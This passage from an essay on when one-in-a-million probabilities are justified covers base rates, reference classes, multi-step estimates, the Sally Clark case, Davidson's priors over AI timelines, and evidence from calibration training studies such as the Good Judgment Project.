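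David Thorstad (2025), a philosopher, objects in *Epistemics* to a similar move in arguments about the far future, where some writers defend an implausible claim by saying that it must have at least a 1% chance of being true. Thorstad replies that such a probability needs evidence too. He would readily give a probability below 10^−100 to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the writers he criticises, answered that his own 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that the carol scenario is far less credible than the hypothesis he was discussing. Both seem to accept that they have to argue about how plausible the particular claim is, which the expected-value formula can't settle.

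### Is 53 a prime number?

Writers also disagree about whether the correction applies even to simple mathematics. In *Infinite Certainty* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that being 99.99% sure of something implies you could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He doubted that anyone could do this with statements like "53 is a prime number".

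Peter de Blanc (2008) supported him by publishing an old chat under the same title. A friend, who had been awake since the previous day, had agreed to pay de Blanc $100 if 7 ever turned out not to be prime. The friend then accepted the same bet on 11, 13 and other primes, and correctly refused 27, 33, 39 and 49. But he also accepted 51, which is 3 × 17, and lost.

*Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* (2013) argues that the friend lost because he got careless, and that this has no bearing on how sure a careful person can be about 53. If 53 weren't prime, it would be divisible by a prime no greater than its square root, which is less than 8. The only candidates are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none divides it. The post also quotes Stuart Armstrong's objection to Yudkowsky's test, that a person can be right to be 99.99% sure of one statement without being able to think of 9,999 others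 equally certain.

The formula still applies to the claim that 53 is prime, but for a different reason than it does to pink unicorns. Of the twenty numbers between 50 and 100 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, ten are prime. Without the proof, a person who knew only this would give 53 about an even chance of being prime, so if the proof were wrong, the claim could easily be false. The claim is nearly certain because the proof is short and anyone can repeat it. If a person makes a mistake in one check out of 100, three independent checks will all be wrong only once in a million times, though three checks by the same exhausted person wouldn't be independent.

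This difference may help explain a conflict Yudkowsky noticed in his own beliefs, which the 2013 post also quotes. He didn't think he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Yet he would have been much more alarmed by a device with exactly a one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. Two statements can have equally good arguments and still differ greatly in how likely they are to be false if those arguments fail.

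People depend on computers to test whether very large numbers are prime. Some programs leave a small chance of error, which further rounds of testing reduce. *probability a number is prime* (2010) raises the question of whether anyone should believe such a result when the calculated chance of error is below 1 in 10^50. That figure excludes the chance of a bug, and Ord and colleagues mention one in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists. When the calculated chance of error is already that small, running a separately written program on another machine would reduce the doubt more than another thousand rounds of the same test.

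## When a very small probability is justified

A possible flaw in an argument limits how far the argument can lower a probability. People still rightly give many events and claims a probability of one in a million or less. They may have counted the alternatives, or have a very long record in which the event never happened. The event may require many unlikely steps, or the claim may be so detailed that it is very unlikely to be true. Some of this support is missing for a technology that nobody has built yet.

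### Counting the alternatives

In a fair raffle with a million tickets and one prize, each ticket has one chance in a million of winning. Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), defined probability in this way, as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones. The cases must be equally likely, and Laplace called judging this "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance". The mathematician d'Alembert misjudged it for a game in which a player tosses a coin up to twice and wins by getting heads. He treated the three possible outcomes (heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice) as equally likely, which made the chance of winning 2/3. But heads at once has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, so the chance of winning is 3/4.

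Most mistakes about a raffle would also leave a ticket's low probability of winning roughly unchanged. Even if the draw is unfair, a ticket holder with no reason to think the unfairness favours her still has about one chance in a million. But if one raffle in 1,000 is rigged in favour of the organiser's nephew, his chance is about 1 in 1,000.

Nobody can make a similar list of equally likely futures for a new technology. Dividing the future into "it arrives" and "it doesn't arrive" doesn't make the chance 50%. Listing a million futures and including the technology in only one doesn't make the chance one in a million either, because that number reflects only how someone chose to write the list.

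### A long record without the event

If an event has a chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, this falls to 5% once *np* reaches about 3. After *n* trials without the event, we can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three. Getting the limit down to one in a million takes about three million trials without the event.

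Very large populations can supply enough trials to justify a very small probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an American's yearly risk of death as 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes. Hundreds of millions of people each add a trial every year, though these trials aren't fully independent, because one disaster can kill many people at once. For terrorist attacks, the risk was 1 in 3.5 million a year between 1970 and 2007, but most of those deaths happened on 11 September 2001, so a record that ended the day before would have given a much lower figure.

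The limit of 3/*n* is not an estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients reacted to the new one. The Rule of Three gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. If a doctor had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and had been 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%, her limit after the same 167 patients would be 0.11% and her best estimate 0.022%. With so little data, the answer depends heavily on what she believed beforehand.

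Using the limit as a cautious estimate of one risk can also lead to understating another. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 babies. She was the first baby to test positive in the screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the researchers had used the limit, 3 in 13,000, as the false-alarm rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Their best estimate of the false-alarm rate, 1 in 14,000, gave a chance of 5.3%.

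Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of daily sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood why the sun rises. Our confidence about tomorrow's sunrise comes mostly from astronomy, and the record alone would justify much less of it.

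Human-level AI has a far shorter record. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) defined it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted 64 years of failure from 1956, when AI research began, to the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected these numbers because the rule gives any event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial. It would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial. Using months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

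Davidson solved this by choosing a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version of his method it falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* years of failure. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure, because someone who already expected a long wait learns little from a few decades without success.

The formula also shows what a one-in-a-million forecast would require. In this version of the method, a first-year chance of 1/*N* means about an even chance of success within *N* years. To give human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance of arriving between 2021 and 2100, someone in 1956 would have had to think it had only an even chance of arriving within about 80 million years. The alternative is to be almost sure that human-level AI is impossible. If its chance of arriving by 2100 is 10% assuming it is possible, the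 chance that it is possible would have to be 1 in 100,000. No record of failure since 1956 could justify a probability that low, so the justification would have to come from an argument.

### Choosing the reference class

Davidson took the first-year chance from four reference classes, and asked what each suggested about human-level AI.

| Reference class | Reasoning | Suggested first-year chance |
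|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successful efforts took a median of 75 years | 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic view, and at least 1 in 3,000 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | There were about ten, and few will arrive in any one decade | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two in history | Below 1 in 130 |
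| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve a given one in about 1 year out of 170 | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considered the first reference class the most relevant. It lists successes and leaves out the fields that failed, but his estimate of 1 in 300 partly allows for this. Mathematical conjectures had the best data but resembled AI the least. He called all four arguments weak. Because he also deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to succeeding, and AI has advanced so much since 2021, his percentages are now useful mainly as a worked example.

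The estimate also depends on the starting date. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, Davidson's method gives an 8.9% chance of human-level AI by 2036 if the count starts in 1956. It gives 12% if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 0.22% if it starts in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work. But a year in the 1990s was a better opportunity to build human-level AI than a year in the Bronze Age. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the 0.22% rose to 5%.

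A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense for such a technology. This is a fair objection to treating the method's results as measurements, but it applies equally to deriving a tiny probability from the fact that the technology has never existed.

The same difficulty arises outside AI. A smoker who runs marathons belongs to two groups, smokers and marathon runners, with very different chances of a heart attack. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every main interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Forecasters often advise starting from the base rate, which, as *Multitudinous outside views* points out, requires first deciding which events count as similar.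 Statistical methods help when someone makes many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), but can't settle the right class for a single case.

The members of a good reference class share the features that affect whether the event will happen, and there are enough of them to give a stable rate. It also helps to try several classes, and to choose each one before seeing the probability it gives. If reasonable classes give first-year chances between 1 in 50 and 1 in 3,000, the answer is uncertain by a factor of 60. A forecaster would be justified in relying on a class that gives one in a million only if it matched the event much better than the others.

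### Multiplying many steps

A scenario can be very unlikely because many things must all happen. Laplace imagined a story that passes through twenty witnesses, each with a 9 in 10 chance of repeating it correctly. The story has a 12% chance of getting through unaltered. A scenario that requires twenty steps with an even chance each, or six with a 10% chance each, has about a one in a million chance of happening.

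Suppose a treaty takes effect only if six countries ratify it, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six ratify is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of an international crisis that makes the treaty popular everywhere. Each country has a 91% chance of ratifying in a crisis and a 1% chance otherwise. Each country's overall chance is still 10%, because 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1. But the chance that all six ratify is now about 0.1 × 0.91⁶, or 5.7%, which is about 57,000 times the chance if their decisions were independent.

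To multiply correctly, a forecaster must judge each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The first country has a 10% chance of ratifying. If it does, there is probably a crisis, so the second has an 83% chance and the others about 91% each. Multiplying these gives the same 5.7%. The forecaster must also look for other ways the treaty could come into force. If a court ruling has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing it into force, the total probability can't be lower than 1 in 1,000, however many countries would otherwise have to ratify.

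A calculation that ignored such connections helped send an innocent woman to prison. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, explains that an expert witness had put the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million by squaring the rate of about 1 in 8,500 for affluent, non-smoking families with a mother over 26. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called this invalid, because unknown genetic or environmental causes could make a second death in the same family much more likely.

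Joyce estimated the chance of two deaths at 1 in 130,000 by multiplying the rate for all families, 1 in 1,303, by a chance of about 1 in 100 for a second death after a first. This is about 560 times the figure the jury heard. Only a factor of 13 comes from the connection between the deaths, since squaring 1 in 1,303, which treats them as independent, gives 1 in 1.7 million. The remaining factor of 43 comes from the choice of reference class. The expert adjusted for the Clarks' income and non-smoking, which lowered the risk, but not for the fact that both babies were boys, which raised it.

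In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Silver's mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each later one. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a low probability in advance may still have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people.

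Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If twenty steps each have a 95% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 36%. Someone who says 80% for each step, for fear of being overconfident, will get about 1% and be too confident that the event won't happen.

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he had judged every step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely. He also points out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who complete each step of a purchase, and do better that way than by guessing the total. But businesses can measure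 each share among customers who have completed the previous steps. For cryonics, Kaufman had to imagine how he would see the world after a series of surprising successes, and he agrees that this is hard.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing routes instead of steps can cause the opposite error. If there are fifty independent routes to a disaster, each with a 2% chance of leading to it, the chance that at least one will do so is 64%. That total means little if 2% was just a stand-in for "very unlikely".

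New technologies often require many steps, so a low estimate may be right. But the steps are rarely independent. More money or faster computers can help with all of them, and engineers who fail with one design can try another. Davidson tested models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. The probability of human-level AI in the early years was much lower in these models than in his simpler one, but within a few decades the estimates were within a factor of two of each other, because researchers might already have completed most of the steps by then.

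### Very detailed claims

A claim can also be unlikely just because it is so specific. Suppose somebody predicts the day on which the first human-level AI will start work and which of forty equally likely cities it will be in. About 27,000 days remain in this century, so there are more than a million such predictions, and at most one can come true. If there is no reason to favour a particular prediction, its probability is below one in a million, even if human-level AI is certain to arrive.

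People often overlook that adding a second condition can never make a claim more likely. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which 68% of participants thought it more likely that Ronald Reagan would support unwed mothers *and* cut funding to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers.

Someone who hears an elaborate story about a singularity, with dates, companies and a villain, can rightly give that story less than one chance in a million. That probability applies only to the detailed story, not to the claim that a singularity will happen in some way. The alternative futures would look just as improbable if someone described them in as much detail.

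A specific claim can also start out very unlikely and become almost certain after a single observation. Laplace imagined finding letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". The chance of getting that word from 14 letters picked at random is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁹. Anyone who saw the word would still believe it was there, and would conclude that somebody had arranged the letters, because that is far more likely than getting the word by chance.

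The jury in the Clark case needed to make the same kind of comparison, because two cot deaths in one family are rare but so are two murders. Joyce put the chance of two cot deaths at 1 in 100,000 and the chance of two murders at about 1 in 217,000, and she thought the murder figure was almost certainly too high. Even with that figure, two natural deaths were more than twice as likely as two murders. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003.

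### Large systems that almost always go one way

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* (From the New World) argues that low probabilities should be normal for very large events, and criticises the habit of giving any conceivable catastrophe at least a 1% chance. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. More complicated systems can also produce extreme probabilities. In a large random network, for instance, a path that visits every point exactly once almost certainly exists if there are enough connections, and almost certainly doesn't if there are too few. The outcome is uncertain only in a narrow range in between.

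The mathematics is right, but it applies only once we know how the system works. Suppose a million people vote independently. If each has a 49% chance of choosing a certain candidate, she will almost certainly lose. If each has a 51% chance, she will almost certainly win. A forecaster who can't tell which of these is true should still give her an even chance.

The blog From the New World considers a similar reply, which it attributes to the AI researcher Neel Nanda among others. The reply is that a person's reasoning is small and fallible, however large the system it is about. The blog answers that evidence can be large too, and that a well-confirmed pattern should stand until somebody finds contrary evidence. Its main pattern is that past scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down eventually, but there have been only a handful of these. If there were five and all of them slowed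 down, the rule of succession would give the next one a 1 in 7 chance of not slowing down. That number is crude, but a few cases can't support odds of a million to one unless we also understand why they slowed down and know that the same cause will operate again.

### Why a forecasting record can't vouch for such numbers

A one-in-a-million forecast may seem more believable from someone with an excellent record. The best records come from tournaments like those the Good Judgment Project entered between 2011 and 2015, in which thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events. Mellers and colleagues describe how researchers tested whether the forecasters' precision was real by rounding the forecasts to coarser scales and checking whether the Brier scores got worse. Rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% significantly reduced their accuracy,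 so these forecasters could reliably distinguish at least 12 levels of probability. Rounding to seven equal categories worsened their average score by about 10%.

This is impressive, but even the finest scale the researchers tested had only 101 categories, roughly one for each percentage point. Such a test can show that someone can distinguish 20% from 30%, but not whether they can distinguish 1% from one in a million, because both fall at the bottom of the scale.

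The Brier score gives forecasters little reason to distinguish a probability of 1% from one in a million. If the event doesn't happen, the 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and the one-in-a-million forecast scores almost zero. The gap is about a thousandth of the superforecasters' average score of 0.093. If the event does happen, the logarithmic score separates the two forecasts much better. With natural logarithms, the 1% forecast scores 4.6 and the one-in-a-million forecast scores a much worse 13.8. A forecast of 0% would get an infinitely bad score.

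The two rules also penalize mistakes differently. Under the Brier score, saying one in a million when the true chance is 1% raises the average penalty by 0.0001, the same as saying 1% when the true chance is one in a million. Under the logarithmic score, the first mistake raises the average penalty by about 0.082 and the second by about 0.010. A forecaster who doesn't know which number is right therefore has a good reason to avoid the more extreme one.

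No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events, though. Suppose a tournament had 500 independent questions about very unlikely events, and none of the events happened. A forecaster who always said one in a million would have good evidence against a rival who always said 1%, because the record would be about 150 times as likely at the lower rate. But the record would be only 1.6 times as likely at one in a million as at 1 in 1,000, so it would be weak evidence against a rival who always said 1 in 1,000.

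Organisers could get enough events by asking about millions of airline flights or lottery tickets. Forecasters could answer those questions well by looking up the accident rate or counting the tickets. A good score would show that they knew how to use a base rate, but it would reveal little about how well they would judge a technology without one.

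## What calibration training changes

Nobody can learn to judge one-in-a-million events by practising on them, because the surprises that would reveal a mistake come too rarely. Calibration training uses quiz questions, which give much faster feedback. People answer many questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and then find out how often they were right. Trainers hope that what people learn will carry over to more important questions.

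### A training session

Hubbard Decision Research, a consulting firm, sells a three-to-four-hour online course called Calibrated Probability Assessments, which Kelly and Mandel (2024) describe in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Trainees take six tests with two kinds of question. For one kind, they judge whether a statement such as "Mars is farther from Earth than Venus" is true and give their confidence, from 50% to 100%. For the other, they estimate a quantity, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, by giving a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer.

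After each test, trainees see the correct answers and compare their score with the score their confidence implied, such as 16 out of 20 for someone who was 80% sure of every answer.

The course also teaches two ways to check an estimate. In the *equivalent bet* test, trainees imagine choosing between two games with a $1,000 prize. In one game, they win if their answer is right. In the other, they spin a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence, say 80%. Trainees who would rather spin the wheel must think their answer has less than an 80% chance of being right, so they should lower their confidence. Those who would rather bet on their answer should raise it. They repeat this until they don't care which game they play. For a 90% range, they test each end against a wheel that wins 95% of the time, because the true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the range and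 a 5% chance of falling above it.

The other check is the *premortem*, which comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. Trainees assume their answer is wrong and explain why. Someone estimating the population of Toronto might realise that they know little about the city and widen their range. Trainees then make any adjustment their earlier results suggest and take the next test.

Trainees learn in the course that well-calibrated people usually capture the true value in 17 to 19 ranges out of 20, and that a score below 14 probably means overconfidence. This warning sign is sensible because a well-calibrated person would score that low only about once in 400 tests. The rule for true-or-false questions is less sensible. Trainees count as not yet calibrated if their score out of 20 differs by more than two from the score they expected, but a perfectly calibrated person who was 75% sure of every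 answer would fail about one test in five by chance.

### Feedback in the laboratory

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. The participants improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

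Three months to a year later, 15 of these people took another test, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe in *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* They compared the trained group with 12 untrained people and 8 experts, all psychologists or research assistants familiar with the research on overconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were among the experts. Everyone answered the same 500 two-option questions, mostly about which of two places had more people.

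| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus share correct | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Share of answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row shows how well people adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff counted a question as hard if the two numbers being compared were close, such as the populations of two similar-sized cities. They calculated sensitivity by dividing the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in the share correct. Someone who gets 60% of the hard questions and 80% of the easy ones right should be 20 percentage points more confident on the easy ones. With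 a sensitivity of 0.3, that person is only 6 points more confident.

The trained people claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained people, and were wrong much less often when they did. But they were no better at recognising which questions were hard. The experts were better at that, but they had overcorrected for overconfidence, and all eight were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the experts had been determined to avoid the mistake they studied in others.

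This comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the experts may have been unusually sensitive to difficulty before they studied the subject. The trained group may also have been lucky that the level of confidence they had learned suited the new questions, since they got about two-thirds of the answers right, much as they had at the end of their training.

Later experiments had mixed results. Benson and Önkal asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and found that feedback about calibration improved it (*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*). Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback about performance reduced overconfidence (*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*). But Martin and Mandel (2025) tried two training programmes, and neither helped (*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve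 Calibration*). More open-minded thinkers were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than the others.

Some training seems to carry over from quizzes to real forecasts. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Under 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. No earlier study had reported similar results, but the researchers regard theirs only as a proof of concept because the effect was small.

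### The Good Judgment Project

The largest trial took place in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency. Five research groups competed to forecast world events. After two years one of them, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's participants made on 344 questions over three years. The researchers had randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without training. The hour-long training taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where suitable. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a quiz with feedback on their confidence.

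| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, and trained teams had almost none. Moore and colleagues put overconfidence across the whole project at about 3%, although their averages of 65.4% confidence and 63.3% accuracy are only about 2 points apart. Even the untrained people who worked alone did better than most participants in laboratory studies, so training can't be the main reason for the project's good calibration.

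The benefit of an hour's training lasted the whole forecasting year, about nine months. This surprised the researchers, because the effects of training had faded in earlier studies. But all the forecasters could see their Brier scores throughout the tournament, which may have helped them remember the lessons. Experience alone did not seem to help, since people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first.

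Training also made forecasts more accurate. Over the tournament's four years, it improved the Brier scores of people working alone by 6% to 12%. In the last year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparisons with similar past events were more accurate than average. This fits the advice to start from a base rate, but the better forecasters may have been more likely to make such comparisons.

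Forecasters did much worse when they claimed to be certain. They gave an outcome a 100% chance in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, a lower rate than for forecasts made with 95% confidence. Accuracy dropped as stated confidence approached 100% in all four groups, including the two with training, and the worst errors came from people who claimed certainty soon after a question opened. A group can therefore be nearly free of overconfidence on average and still be badly wrong when its members claim certainty.

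### Intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel wanted to know whether the Hubbard course worked on professionals. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts about a week before the course and again afterwards, usually within a few days. Each test had 20 true-or-false statements and 20 quantities to estimate, all about the populations of large cities.

Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges, which contained the true value much less than 90% of the time. The course greatly reduced this overconfidence. However, the analysts were already underconfident about the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more underconfident.

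Averaged over both tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. The final figure is so low because overconfidence about ranges and underconfidence about statements offset each other in the average. When Kelly and Mandel ignored the direction of the errors, the average error fell from 33 points to 19, a smaller improvement. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the change might have come from taking a similar test twice. It also can't show whether the effect lasted.

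One reason to be careful with the figures that training companies publish is that the results depend on the task tested. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only statements. The course itself tells trainees how much earlier customers improved, but these are the seller's claims, and a company could make such figures impressive just by testing the task on which people start out most overconfident. Kelly and Mandel had no financial connection with Hubbard, and the Canadian government bought the course at the normal price.

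General claims that training works need the same care. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a consultancy's guide for organisations, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results don't fit this comparison well, because their participants gained almost nothing from the ten sessions after the first.

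### Better judgement or less confidence

Training could reduce overconfidence by teaching people to recognise which of their answers are likely to be wrong, or just by making them less confident about everything. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard, and is 90% sure of each answer. The person gets 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones right, which is 75% overall and gives a Brier score of 0.21.

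If this person learns to say 75% every time, the overconfidence disappears and the score improves to 0.1875. If they learn to tell easy questions from hard ones, and say 95% for the easy ones and 55% for the hard ones, the score improves to 0.1475. Lowering every answer therefore achieves only about a third of the possible improvement. It also stops working when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. On a test with only easy questions, someone who always says 75% will be badly underconfident, because they will be right 95% of the time.

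Something like this seems to have happened to the Canadian analysts. If they had learned to judge their knowledge better, they should have become less confident about their ranges and more confident about the statements. Those who improved most on one task should also have tended to improve on the other, but Kelly and Mandel found no such connection. The course may have encouraged a general loss of confidence, because it taught trainees that most people are overconfident and used a premortem in which they gave only reasons to doubt an answer.

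Friedman tested an even simpler intervention on the security officials he surveyed for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a briefing, which took them two minutes on average, and 643 others did not. The briefing showed how overconfident earlier participants had been, and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain every time.

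Officials who read the briefing had a better (lower) average Brier score than the others, 0.274 compared with 0.291. Their answers were also more cautious, differing from 50% by an average of 23 percentage points instead of 28. Friedman estimates that this extra caution accounts for 91% of the improvement. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 65% to 148%, but even at the lower end caution explains most of the improvement. A figure above 100% would mean that caution helped by more than the total improvement and something else made the scores worse.

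Two minutes of reading is very little time for an improvement of this size. But the briefed officials still did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They also took the survey right after the briefing, so nobody knows whether they would have remembered its lesson a month later.

The Good Judgment Project offers the best evidence that training can improve accuracy as well as lower confidence. Among people who worked alone, those with training were 1.4 points less confident than those without, and were right 0.8 points more often. Roughly two-thirds of the reduction in overconfidence therefore came from lower confidence and a third from better forecasts. The split was almost the same for teams. Accuracy may have improved because the training taught people how to make forecasts as well as how to judge their confidence in them.

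When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained participants felt certain, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for untrained people. They may have become better at recognising what they knew. Or they may only have become less confident about everything, so that only their surest answers stayed at 100%. Those answers would be right more often even if the participants were no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

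### Correcting very small probabilities

People who know they are overconfident can correct their numbers without any new insight into the questions. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, an essay on calibration practice, gives the example of someone who is right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and who decides to say 65% in those cases from then on. A simple way to correct a whole range of probabilities is to shrink their log odds, for example by half, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 67%, close to the 65% in the example.

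Friedman recommends a stronger correction, advising security officials to treat events they judge likely as having a probability closer to 60% than 90%, and events they judge unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. Moving 90% all the way to 60% shrinks the log odds to about 18% of their original size. Friedman doesn't apply this correction to very small probabilities, but the table shows the effect of doing so.

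| Original probability | Log odds halved | Log odds shrunk to 18%, as when 90% becomes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 1% | 9% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 7% |

Halving the log odds makes little practical difference to an estimate of 90%, but it raises an estimate of one in a million to about one in a thousand. For someone who says "one in a million" carelessly, this may be an improvement, and may even be too small a correction. When the volunteers in 1977 gave odds of a million to one, they were right only about 13 times for every error, so their log odds needed to shrink by about four-fifths.

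The same correction makes an already sound estimate badly wrong. If each ticket holder in a million-ticket lottery halved their log odds of winning, each would estimate their chance at about 1 in 1,000, and the estimates would add up to about a thousand expected winners instead of one.

Shrinking log odds towards zero moves every probability towards 50%, which is a sensible starting point for a two-option quiz but not for a lottery. It makes more sense to start from a base rate and shrink only the part of the judgement that comes from further evidence. Suppose comparable events happen 1 time in 1,000, and a forecaster thinks that special features of this case make it a thousand times less likely, or about one in a million. Halving the effect of those features on the log odds gives about 1 in 32,000. An estimate of one in a million for a lottery ticket would stay the same, because it comes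 entirely from counting the tickets. For an event without a good base rate, the forecaster still has to choose a starting point, and that choice may matter more than the amount of shrinking.

Sometimes the right correction is to make forecasts more extreme. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project combined many people's forecasts and then moved the result towards 0% or 100%, because different forecasters often know different things. Suppose four people start from even odds, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each will say 67%, so their average will also be 67%. But somebody who had all four pieces of evidence would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. This doesn't justify doing the same to small probabilities. A correction that doubled the log odds on ordinary questions would turn a 1% forecast into about 1 in 10,000, with no evidence that the forecasters could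 tell those two probabilities apart.

A forecaster's record on ordinary questions therefore can't show how to correct a one-in-a-million estimate, and none of the training trials described here gave people practice at making such estimates. The Hubbard course uses a scale from 50% to 100%, mostly in steps of 10 points, and asks for 90% ranges. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's two-option questions also used a scale from 50% to 100%. IARPA tried to leave out events with a chance below 10% or above 90% because it considered them too easy to forecast. The 1977 experiment came closest, since it let people state odds of a million to one, but it prepared them with a lecture on odds rather than repeated practice with feedback.

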